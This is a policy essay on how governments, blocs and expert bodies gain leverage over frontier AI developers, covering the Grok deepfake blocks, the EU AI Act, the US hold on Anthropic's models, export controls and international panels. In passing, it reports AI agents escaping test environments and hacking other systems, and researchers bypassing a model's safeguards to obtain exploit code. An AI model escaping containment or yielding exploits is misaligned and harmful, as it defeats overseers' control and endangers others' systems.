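Accounts differ on some of these dates. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reported on 26 January that all three countries had restored access by the weekend. RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) reports that an Indonesian official announced the decision on 1 February, which is probably the better date because the official is named. The limit to paying users can't have been a response to the EU's investigation, as RTHK describes it, because *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reported the limit on 12 January, two weeks before the EU acted.

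The timing makes it unclear how much the blocks achieved. Grok's first restriction followed a worldwide backlash and came before the blocks, so the blocks can't have caused it. X's broader limits came a few days after the blocks, but also two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. The British technology secretary had told Parliament that X could face a fine of up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue and a court order blocking the site. France and India were also scrutinising Grok. Any of these pressures could have mattered more to Musk than the two blocks in Southeast Asia.

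The promises to individual governments are better evidence that the blocks had an effect of their own. Indonesia restored access after X gave what the ministry called "a written commitment containing concrete steps" to improve the service and prevent misuse. Malaysia received similar promises. xAI told the Philippines that it would modify Grok for the local market, including the "total exclusion of pornographic content", according to Arab News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*. This went further than a ban on fake pictures of real people, and a European regulator would have been unlikely to ask for it. The company apparently conceded to local law and opinion to regain access to the market.

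In the terms of the model, this was an easy case for the governments. xAI gave up little by making the change, since other countries were already demanding most of it and hardly anyone was prepared to defend the images. Indonesia and Malaysia also lost little by blocking Grok, because their citizens could use other chatbots. The harm was serious enough for a ban to be popular. The result provides little evidence about whether the same governments could make a developer delay a model or pay for an expensive outside test.

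It is also unclear how much X and xAI did after making the promises. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform. That doesn't prove that xAI broke its promise to Indonesia, where the service may work differently. But a written promise is easier to make than to keep, so a government that can't check the product may have leverage over what a company promises but much less over what it does. Indonesia said it would keep supervising Grok and might suspend it again. For that threat to work, officials have to keep testing the service after the press stops covering the scandal.

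The Southeast Asian governments at least acted quickly. Ofcom was still investigating Grok when it published an update in October, nine months after opening the investigation (Ofcom, 2026). The EU's investigation under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, was also unfinished. In December, Vergnolle was still describing it as a test of whether regulators could enforce that law at all, and she asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or better enforcement of what it has. A slow investigation can still achieve more than a block, because it can establish facts and end in a fine or a binding order. Until it ends, though, a company may reasonably doubt that it will face any consequences.

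### The European Union and the Brussels effect

The EU has the strongest record of changing what foreign technology companies do elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. EU rules spread abroad when firms find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere than to run different versions for different places. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, for example, Microsoft extended its main privacy rights to customers worldwide. The effect depends on a market that companies don't want to leave, officials who can enforce the rules, and a product that is hard to split into regional versions.

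Some parts of an AI product are easier to vary by country than others. A company can switch off an image generator for users in France and leave it on in Texas, as X did with some of Grok's functions in places where they were illegal. Training a frontier model one way for Europe and another way for everyone else would mean paying for much of the work twice. Rules on how a developer tests a model or documents its training are therefore more likely to spread than rules about what a chatbot may show its users.

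The EU's AI Act contains both types of rule. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have had to document how they build these models and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

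For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion. OpenAI's maximum today would be lower because the law uses the previous year's turnover. A fine of that size gives a developer a reason to comply even without the threat of a ban, but only because the company wants to stay in the market. If a small country threatened a fine larger than the company's future earnings there, the company could leave.

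The first serious test of these powers may be close. According to a Bloomberg report of 4 December, summarised by Reuters, the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as this month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web cited a Euronews report that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. No government got answers to such questions by endorsing a summit declaration, and a company that ignores the Commission risks more than damage to its reputation.

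Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. This points to a general weakness of market leverage, which works much better on products that a developer sells than on models it keeps to itself. While Anthropic was withholding Mythos, European officials had no product on their market to regulate. A country's customers can influence the terms on which a company releases a model, but they have little influence over whether the company builds it.

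The EU has also been loosening its own rules. Under the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital laws, it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help choose job applicants or decide who gets a loan. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Most now start in December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as machinery and medical devices start in August 2028.

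The EU delayed its high-risk rules but not the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which cover different companies and duties. The high-risk rules fall largely on firms that build AI into particular services and on the banks, employers and hospitals that use them. Many of these organisations are European and had complained about the cost, and the technical standards they needed were late. A developer could still fairly read the delay as a sign that Europe fears losing AI services and investment more than it fears the harms, which would make its threats less believable.

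The same package banned AI tools that undress people in pictures. The ban took effect this week, and the Grok scandal evidently helped persuade European governments to pass it. They were willing to act against a specific harm that voters understood, even while cutting rules elsewhere. If the Commission opens its investigations, it should become clearer whether governments will be as firm about the less visible risks of the most capable models.

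### Does a large market keep a country worth serving?

Leicht doubts that market size will keep giving countries leverage over frontier developers as AI advances. He argues that a middle power needs a strong, profitable sector that uses AI. Without one, developers may find it unprofitable to offer the country their full range of products, especially if they also have to pay for regulatory compliance and local versions. A big enough consumer market might be a substitute, but he considers it less dependable because it assumes that developers will keep earning their profits from consumer products. He thinks this is already happening in the EU, where the size of the economy long compelled technology companies to offer their products despite the costs, but this "has lately started failing".

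His argument fits the Indian figures fairly well. A hundred million people who use a chatbot for free are worth less to a developer than a much smaller number of engineers whose employers pay. The argument fits Europe less well, at least so far. The EU's rules have delayed some products, but OpenAI and Anthropic continue to sell there under the world's most detailed AI law, and Anthropic eventually agreed to let the EU's cybersecurity agency use Mythos.

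Leicht advises middle powers to become strong in whatever limits the usefulness of cheap AI, which could be parts of the chip supply chain, industrial data, robotics, or factories that can quickly make what AI systems design. A country like Germany or Japan would then have something besides customers that AI companies and their home governments need.

One objection is that using a lot of foreign AI makes a country dependent on it. Leicht makes much of this case himself in *The Awareness Gap*, writing that if much of the world comes to run on American models, the United States could "exact enormous control by attaching continued access to conditions". A country that had spent ten years building AI into its hospitals, banks and tax offices would then be under strong pressure to accept those conditions.

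The bargaining model also assumes that the developer decides whether to stay in a market, but its home government can overrule it and may not care much about the lost sales. When the United States barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models in June, their value as customers didn't protect them. Leicht accepts that economic ties are sufficient only as long as AI remains a mainly civilian technology. He still sees some leverage in regulation. If many countries passed rules that slowed the spread of AI, developers would keep their domestic markets, but investors would probably put in less money than they would for a worldwide business.

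Leicht's argument and the objection to it are compatible. As a country's businesses adopt a model, the developer would lose more revenue by leaving, and its departure would also do more harm to the country. Which of these losses grows faster depends mostly on how easily users can switch. A hospital that can move its records and software to another supplier within a month can take its business elsewhere with little risk to its own work, while one that would need three years to switch faces serious disruption if the developer leaves.

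Governments can use purchasing to reduce dependence on a single AI supplier. They can require suppliers to use common formats, keep a second supplier under contract, and pay for an open-weight model as a fallback for essential services. These measures cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so few hospitals will adopt them unless a ministry requires or funds them.

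## What states bring: control of access, votes and blocs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, and American law applies to them wherever their customers live. The US government can therefore cut foreigners off from a model or a chip without asking their governments, so a second American supplier gives a foreign hospital little protection. China is preparing controls of its own. Countries without a frontier developer have to rely mainly on their votes at the United Nations and the groups they can join or form.

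### Licences for chips

Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. A Dutch or Japanese company may also need a licence from the department for a machine it builds at home using American technology. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that this applies to some chipmaking equipment.

The rules also change often, which makes it hard for other countries to plan. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many chips most countries could buy. It largely exempted 18 close partners, but not India or Switzerland, the hosts of the 2026 and 2027 summits. The Trump administration dropped the plan in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. That year it also began to require licences to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and later reversed the decision.

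The latest rule covers rented computing power, which had let Chinese developers use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips have needed a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An operator in Malaysia, for example, now has to consider whether the US government might object to its customers. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. No summit has affected a developer that much, but the rule is only weeks old and the delay is a forecast.

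### The hold on Anthropic's newest models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order sets up a classified process for deciding which AI systems are "covered frontier models", and a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. It expressly rules out compulsory licensing or pre-approval. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency run the arrangement. Tanner and colleagues note that the order doesn't specify what officials should do with the 30 days, beyond establishing whether a model is covered. It is also unclear whether the arrangement will connect with the tests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already runs.

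Ten days later, the same administration used a compulsory power to make Anthropic restrict a new model. A government letter on 12 June ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the model, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had released both versions on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for repairing critical software.

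The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Available to the public | Available to a few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
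| 26 June | Still off | Government approves access for some US organisations |
| 30 June | Government lifts the controls | Government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Available again worldwide | Anthropic reports access restored |

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) also gives the length of the hold as 18 days. The hold may have lasted longer for foreign users of Mythos 5. The Commerce Department's first clearance covered only "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026), and on 30 June Anthropic was still talking with the government about access for its other partners, domestic and international.

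Anthropic and the government disagree about whether the hold was necessary. It followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that several less capable models could find the same flaws, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order denied foreigners something they could get from a Chinese model. In the Fox Business article *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said that the company had been unwilling to address the government's concerns and had damaged its trust. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, since even the finding that would help Anthropic most, CAISI's agreement that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, comes from Anthropic's own post.

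The hold is the clearest case so far of a government deciding whether a frontier model stays on the market, the most demanding kind of influence. It also changed Anthropic's conduct. The company trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, although the filter also stops more harmless coding requests. It promised the US government expanded early access to important models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. Most governments would welcome much smaller commitments from a developer. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, so the hold doesn't account for all of it.

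Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in statute and supported by technical facts.

### Why the hold alarmed other countries

Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so most customers had a fallback and the practical damage was probably modest. The alarm had more to do with how the hold happened. Customers got no warning, and the order made no exception for allies. British citizens lost access along with everybody else, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A bank in Frankfurt could have done nothing to prevent the hold, because the dispute was between Anthropic and Washington.

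The next hold could be worse for foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need a way to check their users' nationality. If developers build such checks, a future order could cut off foreigners but not Americans. American customers, whose complaints may have helped to end this hold quickly, would then have much less reason to complain.

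Brookings treats the episode as proof that the risk to dependent countries "is not abstract". That seems right, though one short hold is little evidence of how often this will happen. There is less evidence of what countries did in response. At the meeting of AI policy specialists in July, participants said that many of Washington's partners wanted reassurance about continued access to American models. Some also said that several firms were turning to Chinese models, or mixing the two, where American ones were harder to get or afford. The specialists were anonymous, and their remarks don't establish how many firms did this.

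The hold also worked against American policy. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of economic affairs, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that the United States must make "American-led systems" the "global default". Foreign ministries will be slower to accept that default if they can lose access to the systems on a Friday evening.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology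 would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The American hold cut off remote use, which the Chinese draft would still allow. A foreign company could keep using a Chinese model through an app as before, but it might have to wait for a licence to run a restricted model on servers in its own country.

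The draft matters most to countries that see Chinese open-weight models as insurance against losing access to American ones. They can keep using models they have already downloaded, but access to later versions may be less certain because the draft would still require licensing for open-source exports, though in a simplified form. China hasn't used the new controls against anyone and has good commercial reasons to keep releasing models, so losing access to new Chinese models is for now only a possibility to plan for.

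### One state, one vote

Fiji and the United States each have one vote in the UN General Assembly. In 2024 the member states agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on digital cooperation, to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular discussion of how to govern it. The Assembly set up both in August 2025 with resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and governments discuss it with companies, researchers and civil society at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

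The consensus broke down when the Assembly had to appoint the panel's 40 members. The United States asked for a vote in February 2026 and lost it by 117 to 2, the Associated Press reported. Only Paraguay also voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The American delegate argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. About 70 members didn't vote, so the large majority overstates the active support a little.

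Days later, the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which leaves out both the panel and the Dialogue. This is probably largely because a majority in New York could outvote the United States, whereas the host in New Delhi wanted its signature. A country with little market power and no chips gets more from a forum where countries vote, at least when they are deciding whether a body should exist.

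The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026 at Palexpo in Geneva, where the 2027 summit will also meet. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia led it. Sessions covered the opportunities of AI, the gap between countries with and without it, safety, and human rights and oversight. According to Tanner and colleagues, it was the first international AI forum to bring all 193 member states together with the other groups.

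The Dialogue didn't produce any binding agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, proposed a pledge on child safety, and wanted all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030, but the Dialogue adopted none of these as commitments. The United States sent a White House adviser, who talked about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

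Several of the specialists whom Tanner and colleagues quote were cautiously positive about the Dialogue, and more than one thought it was the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. Both can be true of a first meeting, but the Dialogue has little time to become more concrete. Its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, whereas the panel has three years. Unless the General Assembly extends the mandate, the Dialogue will end about a month before governments meet again in Geneva for the next AI summit.

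Votes in the UN General Assembly have given poorer countries a chance to be heard and a source of scientific advice that no single government controls. But they can't force Nvidia to sell chips or stop a developer from releasing a model. Specialists doubted that the Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China cooperated on particular problems, such as how to respond when someone misuses an open-weight model.

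### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States and China have been building their own groups. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. China's premier proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries founded it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

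| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Members in mid-2026 | 24 signatories, including the EU | 29 founding countries |
| Latest count | 26 by October, from an activist newsletter | 37 by early August |
| Offer | Supply-chain projects, cooperation on technology security | Training, help finding suppliers, open-source AI, common standards |
| Money | $250 million announced | 5,000 training places pledged by China |
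| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | International organisation with a Council and Secretariat |

Ten partners joined Pax Silica at its June summit, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan. A wider group of 35 countries signed a joint statement on AI opportunity at the June summit. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan as members, but the 24 already include the EU, and Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. A Radical Guide, a newsletter that campaigns against Pax Silica, counts 26 members by October in *From a summit in Washington to farmland in Tarlac* (2026), including Paraguay, which voted with the United States against the UN panel.

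WAICO's members are mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. Russia, Serbia and Belarus are also members. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, soon joined the founders, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China. Ten of the 29 founders are African, although some specialists at the July meeting described WAICO as having few African participants. Pakistan and South Africa did not endorse the New Delhi Declaration, but their membership in WAICO shows that they are interested in AI diplomacy.

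A Chinese research centre cited by SESEC estimates that WAICO's 37 members have nearly half the world's land and people. Population figures suggest that the population share is closer to 40%, and China alone accounts for more than two fifths of that. The large combined population makes WAICO look representative, but it is a poor guide to how much influence Lesotho or Laos will have in the organisation.

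Helberg mentioned several projects to IANS for its report *AI security* (2026): a $50 million logistics platform for Panama, an advanced manufacturing curriculum with Stanford University, and an economic zone in the Philippines. Their funding is less certain than the announcements suggest. In March the State Department announced plans to provide $250 million, but Bureaucracy Times, a little-known American outlet, could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or officials had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The public listing for the Panama project gave its total funding as $0, though this may only be a clerical matter.

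Even if all $250 million arrives, it is a small sum for this industry. Brookings expects five American technology companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. At that rate, they would spend $250 million in about three hours.

WAICO plans to train officials and engineers, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and encourage shared open-source projects. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of communications authorities in former Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards. SESEC gives no budget for any of this. President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Split equally, that would give each of the 36 other members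 fewer than 30 places a year. The July specialists thought China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

Neither group seems to require much of its members on paper. WAICO is more formal, with a Council that can create working groups and admit observers, but the specialists saw no clear commitments in it and thought it was largely for show. Pax Silica is only a declaration, and Helberg described it to IANS as flexible and a "two-way street".

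A draft State Department letter suggests that Washington may want to limit which other initiatives its partners join. The draft, which Reuters reported on 14 August and Brookings summarises, is addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI opportunity statement. Under it, countries that sign the Pax Silica declaration can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Kazakhstan, which had signed up to both groups within weeks, is the obvious case. Reuters couldn't determine whether officials would send the letter, so it is evidence of what somebody in the State Department wanted, not of an American rule. Brookings notes that the draft doesn't name China, and fears that Washington could use such wording against projects that middle powers set up among themselves.

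Bean defends Pax Silica but lists the complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. The July specialists criticised the lack of a public plan. *Science and Technology Daily*, a Chinese newspaper, calls the group an "exclusive small circle" that will raise costs and slow innovation (*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, 2026).

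The most serious opposition to Pax Silica has come from inside a member country, the Philippines. Tens of thousands of people protested there in November, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*. The planned zone in the Philippines covers 1,620 hectares, partly on land that indigenous Aeta communities claim, and an Aeta elder says that officials have already told families to leave, according to A Radical Guide. Joining can gain a government standing in Washington while harming people who had no say in the decision.

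SESEC's main doubt about WAICO is whether members will shape its standards or just adopt Chinese ones. This matters because a ministry that buys to Chinese specifications for ten years will find it expensive to buy anything else. But in August WAICO was still choosing its leaders and had no record to judge it by.

Pax Silica has since moved towards a smaller core. On 15 November, ten of its members signed the San Francisco Declaration, which proposes five working groups on subjects such as AI adoption, supply chains and technology security. The signatories were the United States, Britain, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Four of them have hosted or will host an AI summit, so the countries that set the summits' agenda are not neutral between the two groups. The EU, which had joined Pax Silica in June after France dropped its opposition,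 did not sign.

### What middle powers can do

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (February 2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, sets out four strategies for states that can't match either superpower. A country can specialise in something others need, align with one superpower, share resources with similar countries, or hedge by using several suppliers. The hold on Anthropic's models four months later was a fair test of these strategies.

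The Netherlands is the best example of specialisation, because its company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. This gives the Dutch government bargaining power, but less than it seems, because American export rules cover some foreign equipment and the United States has pressed the Dutch for years to restrict ASML's sales to China. Chatham House also warns that a country can lose a speciality by selling it. Britain let Google buy DeepMind in 2014 for a little over $500 million, which Chatham House considers a major strategic loss.

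The United Arab Emirates aligned itself with the United States, offering capital and energy in return for access to advanced AI, and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data centre programme. Chatham House calls it "a valued partner, not a vassal state". The country got valuable data centres, but the June order still covered Emirati citizens like all other foreigners. The paper recommends a bilateral agreement that guarantees access and sets the conditions for suspending it. That advice looks better since the June order, though nobody knows yet whether Washington would honour such a guarantee in an emergency.

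Hedging did better in this test because a company with a second supplier could keep working. Chatham House's example is Japan, which uses American chips and cloud services while paying for Japanese-language models of its own. Hedging takes skilled staff, costs more than buying everything from one company, and may make every supplier's government suspicious. Hedging limits the damage from a hold but gives a country no influence over whether one happens.

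Sharing is meant to provide that influence, and this is the most theoretical part of the argument. An earlier report by Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, concluded that almost no country could control every layer of AI, from minerals to applications. It recommended "managed interdependence", in which countries accept depending on others but spread the risk across several partners. *Middle power AI agency* builds on this by proposing that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool what needs scale, such as large training runs and testing, while each keeps control over how it uses the results.

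Good evidence supports the first half of this argument. Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors, is building models for robots and factories but plans to train them on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so even a well-funded national effort would remain exposed to American decisions. According to South Korea's science ministry, the country produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. The EU first aimed for €20 billion for AI "gigafactories" and now has a tender with up to €10 billion in public money.

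There is no direct evidence yet that a coalition would win better terms. Brookings relies on an analogy with Airbus, which European governments built into a rival to Boeing, but it also cites Gaia-X as a counterexample. This European cloud project spent years on standards and pilot projects without producing a competitor to the American companies. It largely lacked Airbus's balance sheet, responsibility for delivery and binding customer orders. The comparison is sensible, but two cases from different industries can't show that a coalition on AI would work, especially as Brookings thinks Washington might respond with tighter conditions on chips.

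The two think tanks also differ about how a country should use its strengths. Chatham House wants states to turn a speciality into "leverage". Brookings thinks Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use their chipmaking equipment and memory chips to apply pressure, because doing so would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. It hopes that mutual dependence will restrain everyone. So far that dependence hasn't restrained Washington much, since the June order applied to citizens of the countries that supply its chip industry. But withholding equipment would be very damaging, so Brookings may be right that threatening to do so would achieve little.

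States can also act as brokers. Ha-Chi Tran describes South Korea, Singapore and India as brokers between rivals, and India's success in New Delhi, where the United States and China endorsed the same text, is evidence for this. But all three countries took a side on supply chains by signing the San Francisco Declaration, and none was among WAICO's 37 members in August. They may still be useful go-betweens on testing or standards, because a broker doesn't need to be neutral on everything. Kazakhstan has formally joined both groups, and it may be the first country to find out whether Washington allows that.

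Brookings' most practical proposal is that European, Japanese and South Korean governments commit part of their procurement budgets to one another's suppliers, which would give those firms customers while they were still small. Public authorities in the EU alone spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, 200 times the public money on offer for the gigafactories. World trade rules limit such preferences but allow exceptions for security. The EU has proposed a law that would let public bodies consider more than price when they buy cloud and AI services, but Brookings doubts that the current draft would change much of what they buy.

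## What technical consensus contributes and where it stops

A ministry that can't test a frontier model has to rely on someone else's account of it. The main alternative to the developer's account is technical consensus, meaning agreement among scientific and engineering experts on what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to test them. Two expert groups now write international reports for governments, one that began at Bletchley Park and one at the United Nations. Several governments also run institutes that test models.

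### The International AI Safety Report

Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit, with Yoshua Bengio as chair, and published the rules for it three months later in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The UK government named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as one inspiration in a press release. But the British rules left out the IPCC's best-known procedure, in which governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

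Each country invited to Bletchley Park nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. The chair picks the writers and makes the final decisions about the text. An adviser who disagrees with the near-final version can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix, but can't stop publication. The rules also forbid policy recommendations. These rules formally covered only the first report, though the second followed much the same process.

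A country's nominee doesn't have to be a scientist. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice lists the advisers for July 2025, with professors for Brazil, China and India, but the government's AI coordinator for France, Sony's chief technology officer for Japan and a Commerce Department lawyer for the United States. Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, said in Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) that he worked as a conduit to the country's AI experts. The panel therefore gives the writers technical advice and governments a chance to object.

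Bengio's team published an interim report in time for Seoul, the first full report shortly before Paris, and the second in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi. More than 100 experts, including over 30 writers, contributed to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. The writers limited it to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition had covered. Where researchers disagree, the text usually describes both positions. For example, some economists expect new work to offset job losses, while others expect much lower employment and wages.

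The United States did not back the second edition. It was one of 30 countries on the July 2025 list of advisers, and the 2026 list has only the other 29. Bengio said that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to support the final one. Nobody outside the administration seems to know whether they objected to the content or to international reports in general. No government has a veto, so the report came out anyway. Researchers from Princeton, Stanford and MIT helped to write it. The lack of American support is more likely to matter later, when a diplomat cites the report and can't assume that American officials accept it.

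Even a government that supports the report may not use it in a declaration. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian IT minister, wrote in a foreword to the report that safety and security "remain critical priorities". But the New Delhi Declaration avoids the word "safety", which is in the report's title, so it can't mention the report by name.

The findings also go out of date quickly. The second edition uses evidence published before December 2025, and four months later Anthropic was withholding Mythos because of what it could do to other people's software.

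### The UN scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers more subjects, including health, jobs, human rights and culture, but not military uses. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. According to Tanner and colleagues, the selection drew on 140 countries. The members come from 37 countries, and only the United States, China and Germany have two each. They include computer scientists, economists, doctors, a philosopher and a journalist. The journalist, Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, co-chairs the panel with Bengio.

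The panel first met in March and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Ressa told reporters at a United Nations briefing that the members wrote the text in about a month and a half. She called it "the minimum we all agree on" and the floor of their concern. The disclaimer in the United Nations report is slightly weaker. It describes a "broad consensus" in which no member is expected to endorse every point. Ressa may be right that negotiation removed the most alarming claims, but it could also have removed some reassuring ones, so the report doesn't necessarily understate the risks.

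| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI, except military uses |
| Who chooses the experts | The chair picks the writers; governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints the members |
| Who decides the wording | The chair and writers | The panel |
| How it handles disagreement | Advisers can ask for a footnote or appendix | Members agree broadly, not on every point |
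| Secretariat | Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec research institute | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |

The two reports agree on much, but they are not independent. Bengio was involved in both, as were Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, who sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers on the second Safety Report. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee for the Safety Report, is also on the UN panel. The UN report also cites the Safety Report. Specialists at the July meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought views on AI risk were converging, partly because of these two reports. That convergence is useful for diplomacy, but the reports' agreement would be stronger evidence if they came from separate groups.

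### Why the panel recommends no policies

The panel's report appeared just after Washington lifted its hold on Anthropic's newest models. An Al Jazeera journalist asked why the panel hadn't recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence, as Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) also reported. Ressa said leaving out recommendations made the report usable in "Washington and Beijing and Manila".

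This division of work is sensible, especially for a panel that the United States opposed from the start. A government can accept a finding about what a model can do without committing to a rule. It can also praise the science and then do nothing, which is a real drawback.

The members didn't keep entirely to the rule themselves. They write that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that a UN-based platform is "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. Both may be good ideas, but they are close to recommendations and are not findings in the way that test results are. The second also favours the organisation that created the panel.

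### The institutes that run the tests

Both reports mostly summarise other people's research. The safety institutes produce some of that research by testing models before and after release and developing better tests. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the EU, launched an international network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Members have jointly tested the same models, sometimes in several languages, partly to learn why different teams get different results.

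The renamings of 2025 changed the institutes' priorities more than their methods. When Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, the government said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, insisted that the institute's work would not change. That was mostly true of frontier testing, and the institute has also kept funding safety research on how people can stay in control of advanced AI.

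The American change went further. The Commerce Department told its renamed centre, CAISI, to test for national security risks, assess foreign AI systems and look for backdoors in them. It also asked CAISI to help guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. CAISI still has its testing agreements with leading developers, so it has not abandoned the old institute's work. But foreign ministries now have reason to be careful with CAISI's findings, because it both tests American models and defends their makers' interests abroad.

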